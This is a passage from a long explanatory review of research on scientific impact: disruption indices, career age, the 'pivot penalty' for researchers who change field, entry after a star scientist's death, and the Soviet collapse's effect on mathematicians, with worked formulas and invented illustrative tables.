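- A citation is foundational if the citing paper also cites more of the later papers that built on the cited work than of the work's own references.
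- It is extensional if the citing paper cites more of the work's references than of the later papers.
- It is generalizational if the citing paper cites neither.

The 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" contains two of these kinds of citation. It cites the LSTM, an older type of neural network, along with several papers that developed it further, so this citation is foundational. It uses layer normalization, a technique for making training more stable, as a component and cites it with little of the surrounding literature, so that citation is generalizational.

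The disruption index treats a citation as disruptive when the citing paper cites none of the cited work's references. Fang and Evans found that 74% of these disruptive citations were generalizational, meaning that authors were mostly citing useful tools, datasets and reviews without discussing their history. A paper's disruption score had a correlation of 0.37 with its share of generalizational citations, but only 0.05 with its share of foundational citations. The foundational share also identified Nobel Prize-winning papers and papers that introduced new concepts better than the disruption index did, though here again the researchers were testing their own measure.

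Fang and Evans then returned to age, using averages for 131 countries. Countries with older researchers had fewer generalizational citations, which accounts for most of their lower disruption. These countries also had a weak tendency toward more foundational citations, but it disappeared when they ranked papers against others from the same field and year. So younger scientific workforces seem to produce more work that others can use, but not more work that starts a new line of research.

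This analysis included only papers with at least five citations in five years. The link between younger workforces and higher disruption remained, so papers with three citations are not the only reason for it. This answers part of Larrègue and Gingras's criticism but supports their broader point that a paper with a high disruption score is not necessarily a breakthrough.

The result is less clear when papers have at least ten years to collect citations. One version of the foundational measure, which also accounts for how often people cite the paper's references, then falls with age too, although less steeply than disruption. Comparing countries also can't show what happens to individual scientists as they get older. Countries with older researchers tend to be richer and to have longer-established universities, and either could affect how other scientists use their work.

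### When scientists write their most cited papers

The best-known study of impact over whole careers is *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact* (2016), by Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues. They started with 2,887 physicists who had published for at least twenty years, put each person's papers in order of publication, and recorded where the most cited one came. It was equally likely to be the first paper, the last, or any in between.

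Scientists still tend to have their greatest successes fairly early, but that is because they write more papers then. Suppose a scientist writes 20 papers in her first ten years and 20 more over the next thirty. Each has a 1 in 40 chance of being her most cited, so there is a 50% chance that it comes from the first quarter of her career.

Sinatra and her co-authors explained the pattern with a simple model in which

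$$\text{citations to a paper} = Q_i \times p$$

Here $Q_i$ is a number for each scientist that stays roughly constant throughout their career, and $p$ is a random draw for each paper that represents luck and the potential of the idea. The model has no term for experience. Some scientists have a higher $Q_i$ than others from the start. Lu Liu, Dashun Wang and colleagues later found, in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2018), that a person's most successful works tend to come close together, so the papers are not entirely independent. However, the streak could begin at any point in a career.

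This seems to conflict with Kamal and Baten's finding that beginners' papers get fewer citations. The samples may again explain the difference. Sinatra's physicists all had long careers, and their first papers were as good as their later ones by this measure. Kamal and Baten's beginners include people who never published again. If those people's papers got few citations, beginners as a group would do worse even if nobody's work improved with experience. In that case, a funder who could tell which beginners would stay in research would have no reason to prefer their senior colleagues' papers.

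The random pattern concerns how far a scientist is into her career, not how new she is to a subject. A physicist whose twentieth paper is her first in biology is a newcomer to biology, but the study did not separate such papers from the rest.

### Who takes up new ideas

Packalen and Bhattacharya studied 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers are more likely to build on new ideas. They measured newness using the text of papers rather than citations. They searched papers going back to 1946 for terms, such as the name of a new technique or molecule, and dated each idea by when its term first appeared. A paper counted as trying out a new idea if it used a term that was still recent.

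Packalen and Bhattacharya's method avoids many of the problems with reference lists, but it measures something different from both novelty and disruption. A student who quickly adopts a technique that someone else invented last year is trying out a new idea, but her paper may combine familiar sources and displace no earlier work. Their result therefore supports the view that young researchers are more open to new ideas, but it doesn't show that they produce more of them.

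Packalen and Bhattacharya found that young first authors did best with experienced last authors, whereas Kamal and Baten found that senior co-authors were associated with lower disruption than early-career ones. Both could be true if senior scientists help their students find promising new ideas but also keep the work closer to the existing literature. Cui and his co-authors have some evidence for the second effect, since they found that older colleagues and reviewers lead younger scientists to cite older work. Part of this evidence, Pittwire explains, comes from comparing the references in preprints with those in the final versions.

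### Other possible explanations

Citing habits could produce much of the difference in disruption scores between beginners and senior researchers. Kamal and Baten found that teams with more beginners cite less popular works, though not older or newer ones. They take this as a sign that beginners explore neglected areas. But citing obscure works can also raise the disruption score directly, much as leaving out a standard reference did in the earlier worked example. A list of obscure references may also look more novel, since its journals rarely appear together. Citing habits have also changed over the decades, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) argues that these changes confound the index.

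To test this, researchers could compare beginners and senior authors whose papers cite the same number of equally popular works. Kamal and Baten's interpretation would be much more convincing if the difference in disruption remained, but there would be little reason to credit fresh thinking if it vanished.

Mistakes with authors' names could also matter, because they make experienced researchers look like beginners. Suppose a database holds 1,000 papers by beginners and 9,000 by experienced researchers, each with one author, and the software mistakenly creates a separate new profile for each of 5% of the experienced researchers' papers. Those 450 papers would then be counted as beginners' work, making up nearly a third of the 1,450 papers in that group.

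These mistakes probably aren't random. If they were, they would make the two groups look more alike, and the true association would be stronger than the one Kamal and Baten found. But a journal that supplies poor records may have both misspelt names and missing references, so the same bad record could create a false beginner and raise the paper's disruption score. Papers on which every author seems to be a beginner are the most suspect, because whole teams rarely have no earlier publications. These are also the papers Kamal and Baten found most disruptive. Cui's group is less vulnerable to this problem because requiring three papers removes most profiles created by a single stray one.

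It is also often unclear whose idea a beginner's paper was. Many first papers come from doctoral students whose supervisors chose the topic, obtained the funding and suggested what to read. Supervisors may take on more students when they start ambitious new projects, in which case the projects would be disruptive because of the supervisor rather than the students. Kamal and Baten's finding that beginners do more disruptive work with co-authors who have a disruptive record fits this explanation well.

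A better study would compare the papers each senior researcher wrote with beginners to those the same researcher wrote without them in the same years. This would hold the senior researcher's lasting abilities and tastes constant, although she might still give beginners different kinds of projects from the ones she keeps for herself.

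## Large-scale studies of researchers who change field

Studies of whole careers show how scientists' work changes with experience, but not what happens when they change field. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, examined such moves using 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.72 million American patents. They found that the further people move from their recent work, the less impact their new work tends to have, a pattern they call the pivot penalty. The burden of knowledge theory, developed by co-author Benjamin Jones, gives reason to expect such a penalty.

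### Measuring how far a researcher has moved

Hill and his co-authors did not sort people into those who changed field and those who stayed. They compared the journals that each new paper cites with the journals that the same author's papers had cited over the previous three years. If $p_j$ is the share of the earlier references that went to journal $j$, and $n_j$ is that journal's share of the new paper's references, then

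$$\text{pivot size} = 1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j n_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j p_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j n_j^2}}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two sets of shares. It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have no journal in common, so pivot size runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change).

Suppose 60% of a chemist's recent references went to journal A, 40% to journal B and none to journal C. Her new paper cites nothing from A, and takes 20% of its references from B and 80% from C. Its pivot size is

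$$1 - \frac{(0.6 \times 0) + (0.4 \times 0.2) + (0 \times 0.8)}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2}\,\sqrt{0.2^2 + 0.8^2}} = 1 - \frac{0.08}{0.721 \times 0.825} \approx 0.87$$

Hill and colleagues give three examples of researchers who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020. One had already studied a related coronavirus in camels and had a pivot size of 0.18. Another had worked on HIV and on experimental vaccines (0.51), and the third had built mathematical models of urban crime (0.95).

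A paper with several authors is given the average of their individual pivot sizes. If a newcomer with a pivot size of 0.9 joins three specialists who each have 0.2, their paper scores 0.38. Papers with very large pivots therefore come mostly from people working alone or from teams whose members all changed fields. The study leaves out anyone with fewer than five papers, so its results apply to experienced researchers, not beginners.

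Many pivots don't involve a change of field. The formula treats every pair of journals as equally different, so an ecologist who switches to citing a different set of ecology journals scores as highly as one who starts citing law reviews. When fields were grouped into 22 broad categories, the average pivot size was about 0.5 for researchers who stayed in the same category and about 0.7 for those who moved to a new one.

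A database could record a false pivot if it merged two people's papers under one author. Hill and his co-authors checked ten authors with pivot sizes above 0.95 against their CVs and other public profiles. All ten high-pivot papers belonged to those authors, as did at least 96% of the 158 papers checked. The sample is small, but the penalty also appeared among people with rare surnames, whom databases are less likely to confuse.

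### The size of the penalty

Papers with the smallest pivots had a hit rate of 7.4%, compared with 2.2% for those with the largest. Papers with the smallest pivots also received about 30% more citations than the average for their field and year, while those with the largest received about 55% fewer.

Larger pivots were associated with lower impact in 93.5% of the 153 fields that had enough papers to test, and the exceptions contained only 0.18% of the papers. The same was true in 91.3% of 127 patent classes. High-pivot patents were also worth less to the companies that owned them, judging by how share prices moved on the day the patents were granted.

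Three of those exceptions are small areas of computing, including distributed computing and computer hardware. The database treats each year's edition of a conference as a new journal, so computer scientists who cite the same conference every year can appear to change direction when they haven't. The larger fields of computer science showed the usual penalty, but the measure of pivot size is probably less accurate there too.

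Differences in citing habits and citation windows affect this result less than they affect the disruption index. The penalty was about as steep for papers with at least 50 references as for papers with at least five. It was also similar whether Hill and colleagues counted citations over two, five or ten years. If the penalty arose only because readers take time to notice unusual work, it should have been smaller over the longer periods.

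About a third of the gap exists because people who make large pivots tend to get fewer citations wherever they publish. Among papers from 2010, those with a pivot size of 1 were 7.8 percentage points less likely to be hits than those with a pivot size of 0. The difference shrank to 5.3 points when Hill and his co-authors used individual fixed effects to compare each researcher's papers only with each other.

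Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* reports that, across the whole study, a researcher's lowest-pivot papers were 2.1% more likely to be hits and their highest-pivot papers were 1.8% less likely. These are presumably percentage points, which would make the gap within one researcher's work 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 points for all papers pooled.

The penalty for changing field is smaller than the gap between 7.4% and 2.2%, because most changes of field are not complete pivots. Hill and his co-authors estimate that moving to a new field lowers the chance of a hit by about 40%, which may be somewhat high. They combined the average rise in pivot size, from 0.5 to 0.7, with the slope of the penalty. But on the straight line they fitted to papers from 2010, the hit rate falls from about 5.6% to 4.3% between those two points, or by about a quarter. They describe the penalty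 as growing over time, so the loss may be larger now.

### The most cited papers

Even if large pivots usually disappoint, they could produce more than their share of the greatest successes, as newcomers did in the earlier example of two bell curves.

Hill and colleagues compared the tenth of papers with the smallest pivots to the tenth with the largest. Low-pivot papers were between three and seven times as likely to pass citation thresholds from the top 10% to the top 0.1%, and their advantage was greatest at the highest thresholds. High-pivot papers were over-represented only near the bottom of the citation ranking, where papers in the least cited tenth were almost twice as likely to have a large pivot as a small one.

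This is strong evidence against the variance argument as it applies to experienced researchers who change direction, at least when success is measured by citations. The study leaves out beginners, so it doesn't test whether the argument holds for them.

It also helps explain why there are so many stories about successful outsiders. The top 0.1% of 25.8 million papers is about 25,800 papers. If only 2% of those had very large pivots, that would still be more than 500. Those would be enough examples to fill a book, even if brilliant papers by people far from their usual work were much rarer than those by people who had hardly moved.

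### More unusual sources and fewer readers

Researchers who move further from their earlier work write more novel papers. Hill and his co-authors found that papers with larger pivots tended to cite more unusual pairs of sources, so they were novel for science as a whole and not just for their authors. This supports the theory that researchers who change field bring in knowledge from elsewhere.

However, the most successful papers in Uzzi's study combined a few unusual sources with otherwise very conventional ones, and high-pivot papers tend to lack the conventional part. Dashun Wang, who led the pivot study with Jones, told Physics World that researchers should base a new project on the conventions of their old field or the one they are entering.

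That may be sensible advice, but the study's figures give it only limited support. Hill and colleagues compared papers whose sources were almost equally conventional, all from the middle 2% of papers on that scale. Among those papers, a complete pivot was still associated with about a 10-percentage-point lower chance of a hit, and also controlling for novelty barely changed this. A shortage of conventional sources therefore doesn't seem to be the main reason for the penalty, and a newcomer can cite a field's standard papers without understanding what those papers got wrong.

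High-pivot papers were also less likely to be cited in patents. A patent citation is one sign that inventors found a use for a paper, and citations by other researchers might miss some of these practical uses.

Many high-pivot papers never reach a journal. Of 1.07 million preprints released between 2015 and 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots came out as published articles within five years, but only two-thirds of those with the largest pivots did. If that ratio applied to all papers, the hit rate for the largest pivots would fall from 2.2% to about 1.5% once unpublished work was included, a reduction of one-third. (Hill and his co-authors write "two-thirds lower", which seems to be a slip.)

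### Expertise or reputation?

High-pivot papers may get fewer citations because their authors understand the new subject less well. Or the papers could be just as good, but cited less because readers in the new field have never heard of the people who wrote them. The difference matters for policy because expertise takes years of study to gain, while better introductions might be enough to make up for a lack of reputation.

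Hill and his co-authors tried to separate the two by looking at people who had published several papers in the same journal. A journal's readers are much the same from paper to paper, so an author's reputation among them should be similar too. The penalty was 26% less steep when each person's papers were compared only with their others in the same journal, rather than across all journals. Roughly a quarter of the penalty within one person's work may therefore come from where the work appears and who reads it.

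I would not put too much weight on the exact figure. Someone who publishes twice in the same specialist journal probably hasn't moved very far, so the test provides little evidence about a chemist who turns to linguistics. The quality of a paper may also affect which journal publishes it. If a weak paper ends up in a journal that few people read, comparing papers only within journals misses part of the loss caused by a lack of expertise.

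Early-career researchers provide another test, because they have had little time to build a reputation they could lose by moving. Hill and his co-authors compared people at different career stages who had each published exactly five papers in the previous three years. They again compared each person only with themselves, and found that a complete pivot lowered the chance of a hit by 5.0 points for researchers one to three years into their careers, 3.7 points for those at four to nine years, and 3.1 points for those at ten years or more. The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that early-career researchers avoid the penalty.

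In the full sample, without individual fixed effects, the penalty grew with career age. Hill and colleagues call this effect small because each year adds 1.6% to the basic penalty, but over thirty years the increase comes to nearly half of the basic penalty. The two comparisons give opposite results, so it is unclear whether the penalty for changing direction is larger for young or old researchers.

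Larger teams and teams with new co-authors had higher impact, but within each kind of team, papers with larger pivots still had less impact. Researchers making large pivots were also less likely to acknowledge a grant, perhaps because funders had paid them to continue their old work. But lack of funding doesn't explain the penalty, because larger pivots had less impact both with and without a grant.

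Counting new co-authors is a poor way to test the theory that field-changers do best alongside established researchers, because a new co-author may not be an expert in the new field. Two physicists who have never worked together and write a biology paper count as new collaborators, but neither can tell the other what biologists have already tried. Testing the theory requires measuring whether the co-authors are established in the new field.

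### Researchers whose sources lost their credibility

Even when a study compares each scientist only with themselves, the timing of a move can bias the results. A scientist who is running out of ideas may look for a new subject, and a decline that had already begun would then look like an effect of the move.

Hill and his co-authors therefore looked for events that pushed researchers away from their subject, and chose retractions, in which a journal withdraws a paper because of error or misconduct. They started with 13,455 retracted papers and found 164,988 authors who had cited one of them before its retraction. These authors had not written the retracted papers and had no part in the error or misconduct, but some of the work they were building on had turned out to be unreliable.

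For comparison, they used 162,793 authors who had cited other papers from the same journals and years and had similar publication records. They measured how much each group changed after the retraction and subtracted one change from the other. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affected both groups equally.

The average pivot size of the affected authors rose by 0.025 relative to the comparison group, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points. Among the 18,505 authors who had cited a retracted paper at least twice, pivot size rose by 0.037 and hit rate fell by 0.7 points. People who had relied more on the withdrawn work would be expected to move further, so this larger effect makes coincidence a less likely explanation.

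If the extra pivoting caused the whole fall in impact, one can work out the effect of a complete pivot by dividing one change by the other:

$$\frac{-0.004}{0.025} = -0.16$$

A complete pivot would then lower the chance of a hit by about 16 percentage points, three times the 5.3-point drop in the ordinary comparison of each person's papers. Hill and his co-authors get almost the same figure with a more formal version of this calculation.

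The difference could mean that forced moves are worse than chosen ones. A researcher who chooses to change subject usually has an idea for the new one, while someone whose subject has collapsed may not. But the retraction probably hurt these authors in other ways. They may have lost months of work, and readers may have become suspicious of the whole topic, including new papers by people who stayed in it. If so, pivoting caused only part of the fall, and 16 points is too high an estimate of its effect.

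A smaller test in psychology shows that such calculations can give impossible results. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 studies from 2008 and failing to replicate 64 of the results. Among 843 authors who had repeatedly cited the failed studies, pivot size rose by only 0.014 but the hit rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. The same calculation implies that a complete pivot would lower the chance of a hit by 112 percentage points. The estimate is very imprecise, but it suggests that the failed replications harmed these researchers' impact mostly in ways other than by making them pivot.

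The retraction study is good evidence that people who have to leave a line of research do worse afterwards. It is weaker evidence about how much of that loss comes from working on something unfamiliar, and weaker still about people who change field by choice, like Delbrück, a physicist who moved into biology because a question there attracted him.

### Moving towards COVID-19

The pandemic, by contrast, drew researchers towards a new subject. The project began by studying this shift. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reported that scientists in every field had made large jumps from their earlier research to study COVID-19. The published study compares about 83,000 papers on COVID-19 with 2.63 million other papers from 2020.

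These papers had had little time to collect citations, so Hill and his co-authors scored each one by the share of its journal's papers from 2000 to 2019 that had become hits. This score reflects what editors and reviewers thought of a paper more than how later readers used it, and in 2020 editors had strong reasons to favour papers about the virus.

Papers on COVID-19 appeared in better journals on average, but this advantage shrank the further researchers moved from their previous work. A virologist could benefit from the demand for work on the virus without moving far. For someone from a distant subject, the pivot penalty offset the advantage of writing about a topic in demand.

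Some of the advantage also came from who wrote the papers. In more than 80% of fields, researchers who published on COVID-19 were further into their careers than their colleagues and had more impact with their earlier work. They also worked in teams about 28% larger than usual for their fields. Hill and his co-authors still found a substantial penalty after adjusting for earlier impact, career age, team size, new co-authors and funding.

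The penalty was less consistent across fields for COVID-19 research, however. Larger pivots were associated with publication in worse journals in 59.5% of fields for COVID-19 papers, compared with 89.5% for other research from 2020. If there were no relationship, the figure would be about 50%. Many fields had few COVID-19 papers, which makes their results noisy. Experience may also count for less when a subject is only a few months old, as the burden of knowledge would predict, although scientists already knew a great deal about coronaviruses and epidemics.

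### What happens after the move

Pivot size compares a paper with the author's previous three years of work, so it falls quickly once someone settles into a new field. Return to the chemist in the worked example, and suppose that her earlier references came from three papers, with reference lists of equal length. She then writes a series of papers that all divide their references among the three journals in the new way. Their pivot sizes are:

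| Paper in the new field | Pivot size |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.21 |

By her fourth paper, a researcher who has changed field counts as having hardly moved, though she may have spent only a year in the new field and still be a newcomer in the ordinary sense. If all three of her old papers drop out of the three-year window, her pivot size will be zero. Using all of an author's earlier papers, instead of only those from the last three years, gives a similar overall penalty but doesn't show how the same people fare as they gain experience.

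The penalty therefore reflects the early part of a move. Hill and colleagues did not follow people who changed field to see whether they caught up with their new colleagues, or how long it took. Dashun Wang told Physics World that changing direction carries a penalty "at least initially". A study of pivots would treat Crick's first papers in biology very differently from his later ones.

Doctoral students provide some evidence about what happens after several years of training. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* examined 171,347 applications to one American university between 2013 and 2023, 38.5% of them for a doctorate in a different subject from the applicant's previous degree. It measures the distance between the two subjects by comparing the text of their papers rather than the journals those papers cite.

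After adjusting for grades and other characteristics, an average change of subject lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Applicants who changed subject and enrolled took longer to finish. Their rate of graduation at any given time was about 10.7% lower than that of students who had stayed in their subject.

But their publications and citations were similar to those of other students. They were also no more likely to be in the top 20% of their group for citations, so again there was no sign of a higher chance of great success to offset the drawbacks of switching. A top-20% threshold is too low to show much about breakthroughs, though. These students had passed a selective admissions process, and many had made small moves, such as from electrical engineering to computer science. With those caveats, the results suggest that people who change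 field early and then train in the new one mainly lose time, and may not suffer a lasting loss of impact.

A recommendation from someone who had published in the new field seemed to reduce the penalty in admissions by about three-quarters. The estimate was not statistically significant with the study's main measure of distance, but it was with two others. If the estimate is right, an established researcher's recommendation can partly make up for a newcomer's lack of a record.

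### Objections and disagreements about policy

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, asked one reviewer to assess a working-paper version of the pivot study. The reviewer praised its data and breadth but thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough (Kao and Reinstein, 2025, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*). The reviewer also raised the timing of rewards and changes in journal preferences as other possible explanations, and questioned the use of journals instead of fields.

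The objection about journals has a fairly good answer. Hill and his co-authors repeated the analysis using 154 fields instead of 40,225 journals, so that moving between two ecology journals no longer counted as a pivot. Only about 5% of papers then had a pivot size above 0.5, but the penalty remained. The results for different citation windows show that the penalty doesn't fade as papers age, but not whether the author's later papers recover.

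Citations to a pivoting author's own paper can miss some of the benefits of pivoting. Suppose a physicist introduces biologists to a useful method in a clumsy first paper, and a biologist publishes a better version two years later. Most people will then cite the biologist. Biology has gained from the physicist's move, but the physicist has only a poorly cited paper to show for it. Gamow's mistaken idea about how DNA codes for proteins helped biologists in roughly this way.

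*Nature*, which published the study, also ran an editorial about it. According to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*, the editors argued that institutions should encourage researchers to explore new fields and that occasionally leaving one's specialism should not harm a career. An opinion piece in Undark (2025) cautions that part of the penalty reflects the real difficulty of learning a subject. A cell biologist who wants to contribute to linguistics should have to learn its history and methods.

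These positions are compatible if a paper is judged separately from the researcher's career. Readers should be free to ignore a biologist's weak paper about linguistics, but a university could still decide not to penalize the biologist for trying something new. Wang suggests giving people who change field protected time, or pairing them with established scholars in the new field. Both proposals assume that the main problem is a lack of expertise, which fits the evidence better than the idea that readers are merely prejudiced against newcomers.

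### Inventors who enter new fields

Arts and Fleming (2018), in *Paradise of Novelty — Or Loss of Human Capital?*, found the same trade-off in patents. Inventors who entered fields new to them produced more novel patents, but less valuable ones. The study measured novelty by whether a patent made new combinations and value by how many citations it received.

Arts and Fleming compare patents that the same inventor produced at the same company, so a change of employer can't explain the result. An inventor's assignments can still change within a company, however, and Arts and Fleming describe their results as correlations.

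Arts and Fleming found that the loss of value was smaller when the newcomer worked with experts. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty persists in teams with new co-authors. Both can be true, because Arts and Fleming looked for expertise, while Hill and colleagues checked only whether people had worked together before. The penalty can also persist in a group while being smaller there. The result on experts is the better guide for someone deciding how to enter a field, and it is what the burden of knowledge predicts.

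### Surprising papers from distant disciplines

Feng Shi and James Evans appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts* (2023). Their statistical model predicts which topics and which cited journals are likely to appear together, and they treated a paper or patent as surprising if the model gave its combination a low probability. Surprising work was more likely to be highly cited, and it was most common when researchers from one discipline addressed a problem for readers in a distant one.

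It is tempting to conclude from this that researchers from distant disciplines are more likely to write highly cited papers. That doesn't follow, as an invented field with 10,000 papers shows:

| | Papers | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established researchers, surprising | 900 | 108 | 12% |
| Established researchers, ordinary | 8,100 | 405 | 5% |
| Outsiders, surprising | 400 | 24 | 6% |
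| Outsiders, ordinary | 600 | 6 | 1% |

In this example, 10.2% of surprising papers are hits, compared with 4.7% of ordinary ones. Outsiders write more surprising papers than established researchers do (40% of their papers, compared with 10%), yet only 3% of outsiders' papers are hits, compared with 5.7% of established researchers'. Surprise raises the hit rate in both groups, but the outsiders' lack of expertise lowers theirs by more than their surprising ideas raise it.

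The two studies also measure distance differently. Shi and Evans measured the distance between the authors' background and their audience, while pivot size measures how much the authors' sources have changed. Suppose the chemist from the worked example applies her usual method to a problem in ecology and publishes the result in an ecology journal. Half of her references go to journal A, 30% to B and 20% to C, the ecology journal. She has reached a distant audience, but her pivot size is only 0.06 because she still relies mostly on what she already knew.

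A researcher can therefore produce surprising work in a new field without incurring much of the pivot penalty, if the problem suits methods she has already mastered. In Luria and Delbrück's experiment, for example, Delbrück supplied mathematics he knew well, and Luria knew the bacteria. The penalty is likely to be greater for someone who leaves her old expertise behind and tries to compete with specialists in theirs.

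## Natural experiments on who enters a field

Researchers usually choose whether to enter a field, which makes it hard to separate the effects of entering from the reasons for entering. Separating them is easier when an outside event opens up a field or changes its pace, because the researchers did not choose the event.

The retractions in the pivot study were events of this kind that pushed people out of a subject, but the death of a leading scientist can draw people in.

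### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied what happened after 452 eminent life scientists died between 1975 and 2003. These scientists died at an average age of 61, while still active in research. They belonged to an elite of 12,935 people, about 5% of the profession, whom Azoulay and his co-authors selected by funding, citations, patents, academy membership and early-career awards.

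The researchers defined each star's subfields without using citations or collaborations, because the star's death might change both. They used PubMed, an index of biomedical papers that can find related articles by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each paper the star published as last author in the five years before death defined one subfield, made up of the articles related to that paper.

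Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco who died in 2003, had 12 papers of this kind and therefore 12 subfields. One was about how yeast forms spores, and PubMed found 72 related articles. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total.

For comparison, Azoulay and his co-authors looked for papers in the same journal and year whose last author was a star who was still alive. The two papers had to have similar numbers of authors and citations, and the two stars had to be within five years of each other in age. One match for the yeast paper was a paper on hepatitis C from the biophysicist Alan Perelson. This gave 31,142 comparison subfields, each with the same notional date of death as the subfield it matched. They then estimated

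$$E[y_{it}] = \exp\left(\gamma_i + \delta_t + f(a_{it}) + \beta_1 \text{After}_{it} + \beta_2 \text{After}_{it} \times \text{Died}_i\right)$$

where $y_{it}$ is the number of papers in subfield $i$ in year $t$. The term $\gamma_i$ is a separate baseline for each subfield, $\delta_t$ allows for the growth of science as a whole, and $f(a_{it})$ allows for the subfield's age, because subfields tend to grow and then fade. $\beta_1$ is any change after the date of death that both groups share, and $\beta_2$ is the extra change where the star really died. For papers by people who had never written with the star, $\beta_2$ was 0.082, which is a rise of $e^{0.082} - 1$, or about 8.5%.

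After the star's death, papers by former co-authors fell by about 21%. These co-authors had written about 11% of the papers in a typical subfield, so for every 100 papers, theirs would fall from 11 to about 9, while other people's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total rises by about 5%, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. These counts exclude the star's own papers. The decline among co-authors and the increase among others both began only after the death and grew in the following years. Papers by non-collaborators also increased after sudden deaths, when the star had no time to choose successors.

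The increase was concentrated among highly cited papers:

| Citation rank among biomedical papers of the same year | Change in number of papers by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | -2.8% |
| Second quarter | +0.8% |
| Third quarter | +3.1% |
| Top 25%, excluding the top 5% | +13.3% |
| Top 5%, excluding the top 1% | +26.1% |
| Top 1% | +37.7% |

The first three changes are small enough to be due to chance. The last is clearly above zero, though its plausible range is wide, from about 17% to 61%. Non-collaborators' papers rose by 8.5% overall and their hits by at least 26%, so the additional papers were roughly three times as likely to be hits as the ones non-collaborators would have written anyway.

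Some of this success may have come from weaker competition. If the star had lived, she would have kept publishing in the subfield, and some of the citations that went to the entrants would have gone to her papers. Citation counts can't separate that effect from an improvement in the work.

The new papers were on the subfield's central topics but drew on different sources. Papers that cited nothing from within the subfield increased by about 14%, while those that cited some of its earlier work did not increase. The new papers also tended to cite more recent work and use newer combinations of subject keywords. They had high impact but were not especially disruptive, as measured by the disruption index. Azoulay and his co-authors concluded that the entrants had added new ideas without necessarily displacing the old ones.

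### Who the entrants were

Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield while the star was alive. The star's direct competitors, who were already working there, contributed much less. Azoulay and his co-authors call the entrants outsiders, but point out that they were "not necessarily novice scientists".

Very few of the scientists Azoulay and colleagues studied could have been beginners. The study could identify authors only if they had held a post at an American medical school or received funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Only 1.24% of the related articles were by scientists publishing for the first time. When a paper had several identifiable authors, Azoulay and colleagues classified it by the author who had worked most in the subfield, so a student's first paper with an experienced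 supervisor would count as the supervisor's. The study therefore provides almost no evidence on whether beginners do better once a leading scientist is gone.

The entrants may not have come from distant fields either. A subfield in this study typically had fewer than 80 papers when the star died, and half of all pairs of the same star's subfields had no papers in common. By this standard, Herskowitz himself could have looked like an outsider when he moved between his own yeast projects. The entrants were practising scientists who had stayed out of the star's circle, and most of them probably came from neighbouring areas.

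This helps reconcile their success with the pivot penalty. An entrant could take up a dead star's problem while relying on sources she already knew, so her pivot size could be small. Also, although the deaths were outside anyone's control, the entrants chose to enter, and people with a promising idea for the subfield were the most likely to do so. The study therefore shows how losing a star affects a subfield, but not that a typical scientist would do better by moving into one.

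### What had kept them out

Few of the stars seem to have used power over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that review NIH grant applications, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and his co-authors think the prospect of challenging someone so eminent deterred outsiders.

The increase in outside papers was larger where the star had been more prominent. It was about 13% in the subfields of stars with above-median citations, compared with 4% for the rest. It was 18% in the subfields of stars with more NIH funding and 1% in those of stars with less.

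Former collaborators may have continued to discourage entry after the star's death. Among the more eminent stars, papers by outsiders rose by about 14% when few of the star's collaborators had sat on NIH panels, but did not detectably rise when more had. Entry also seemed weaker in subfields whose members mostly wrote papers with one another, although that difference could be due to chance.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result because only the deaths were random, not which stars had powerful friends or large grants. A heavily funded star might, for example, have worked on more promising problems, which would attract people whether or not they had feared her.

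The entrants did not publish more papers or win more grants overall, so their work in these subfields must have partly replaced work in others. Azoulay and his co-authors could not say whether science as a whole had gained, since that depends on what the entrants would otherwise have discovered.

### The Soviet collapse and the pace of mathematics

A field that is easy to enter may still be hard to keep up with. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) used the collapse of the Soviet Union to study how a field's pace affects specialists and generalists. Soviet mathematicians had led the world in some subfields, including integral equations and Fourier analysis, but their government had restricted travel, foreign publication and contact with colleagues abroad. Around 1990 their results suddenly became available. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician,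 told the *New York Times* in 1990 that a problem had stumped him for 20 years and nobody he asked in America could help. He learned from a Soviet colleague that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems.

The study covers 6,358 non-Soviet mathematicians who had each published at least four papers in pure mathematics in the 1980s. The researchers measured how widely each one had ranged across 33 subfields with

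$$\text{diversification} = 1 - \sqrt{\sum_{s=1}^{33} p_s^2}$$

where $p_s$ is the share of the person's papers in subfield $s$. Specialists had published in only one subfield and so scored 0. Generalists were the top 10%, with scores above 0.290. Someone whose papers were split evenly between two subfields would score $1 - \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}$, or 0.293, and just qualify. These "generalists" were still pure mathematicians, and much less of a mixture than a physicist who takes up biology.

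Teodoridis and colleagues made three comparisons at once: before and after the collapse, specialists against generalists, and people in the subfields most affected by Soviet work against people in other subfields. They used individual fixed effects, so lasting differences in ability can't explain the results. They measured output by counting each paper as one plus its number of later citations.

Setting the output of generalists in the less affected subfields after the collapse at 100, and allowing for how each group had been doing before it, the estimates work out roughly as follows:

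| | Less affected subfields | Most affected subfields |
|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 63 |
| Specialists | 78 | 90 |

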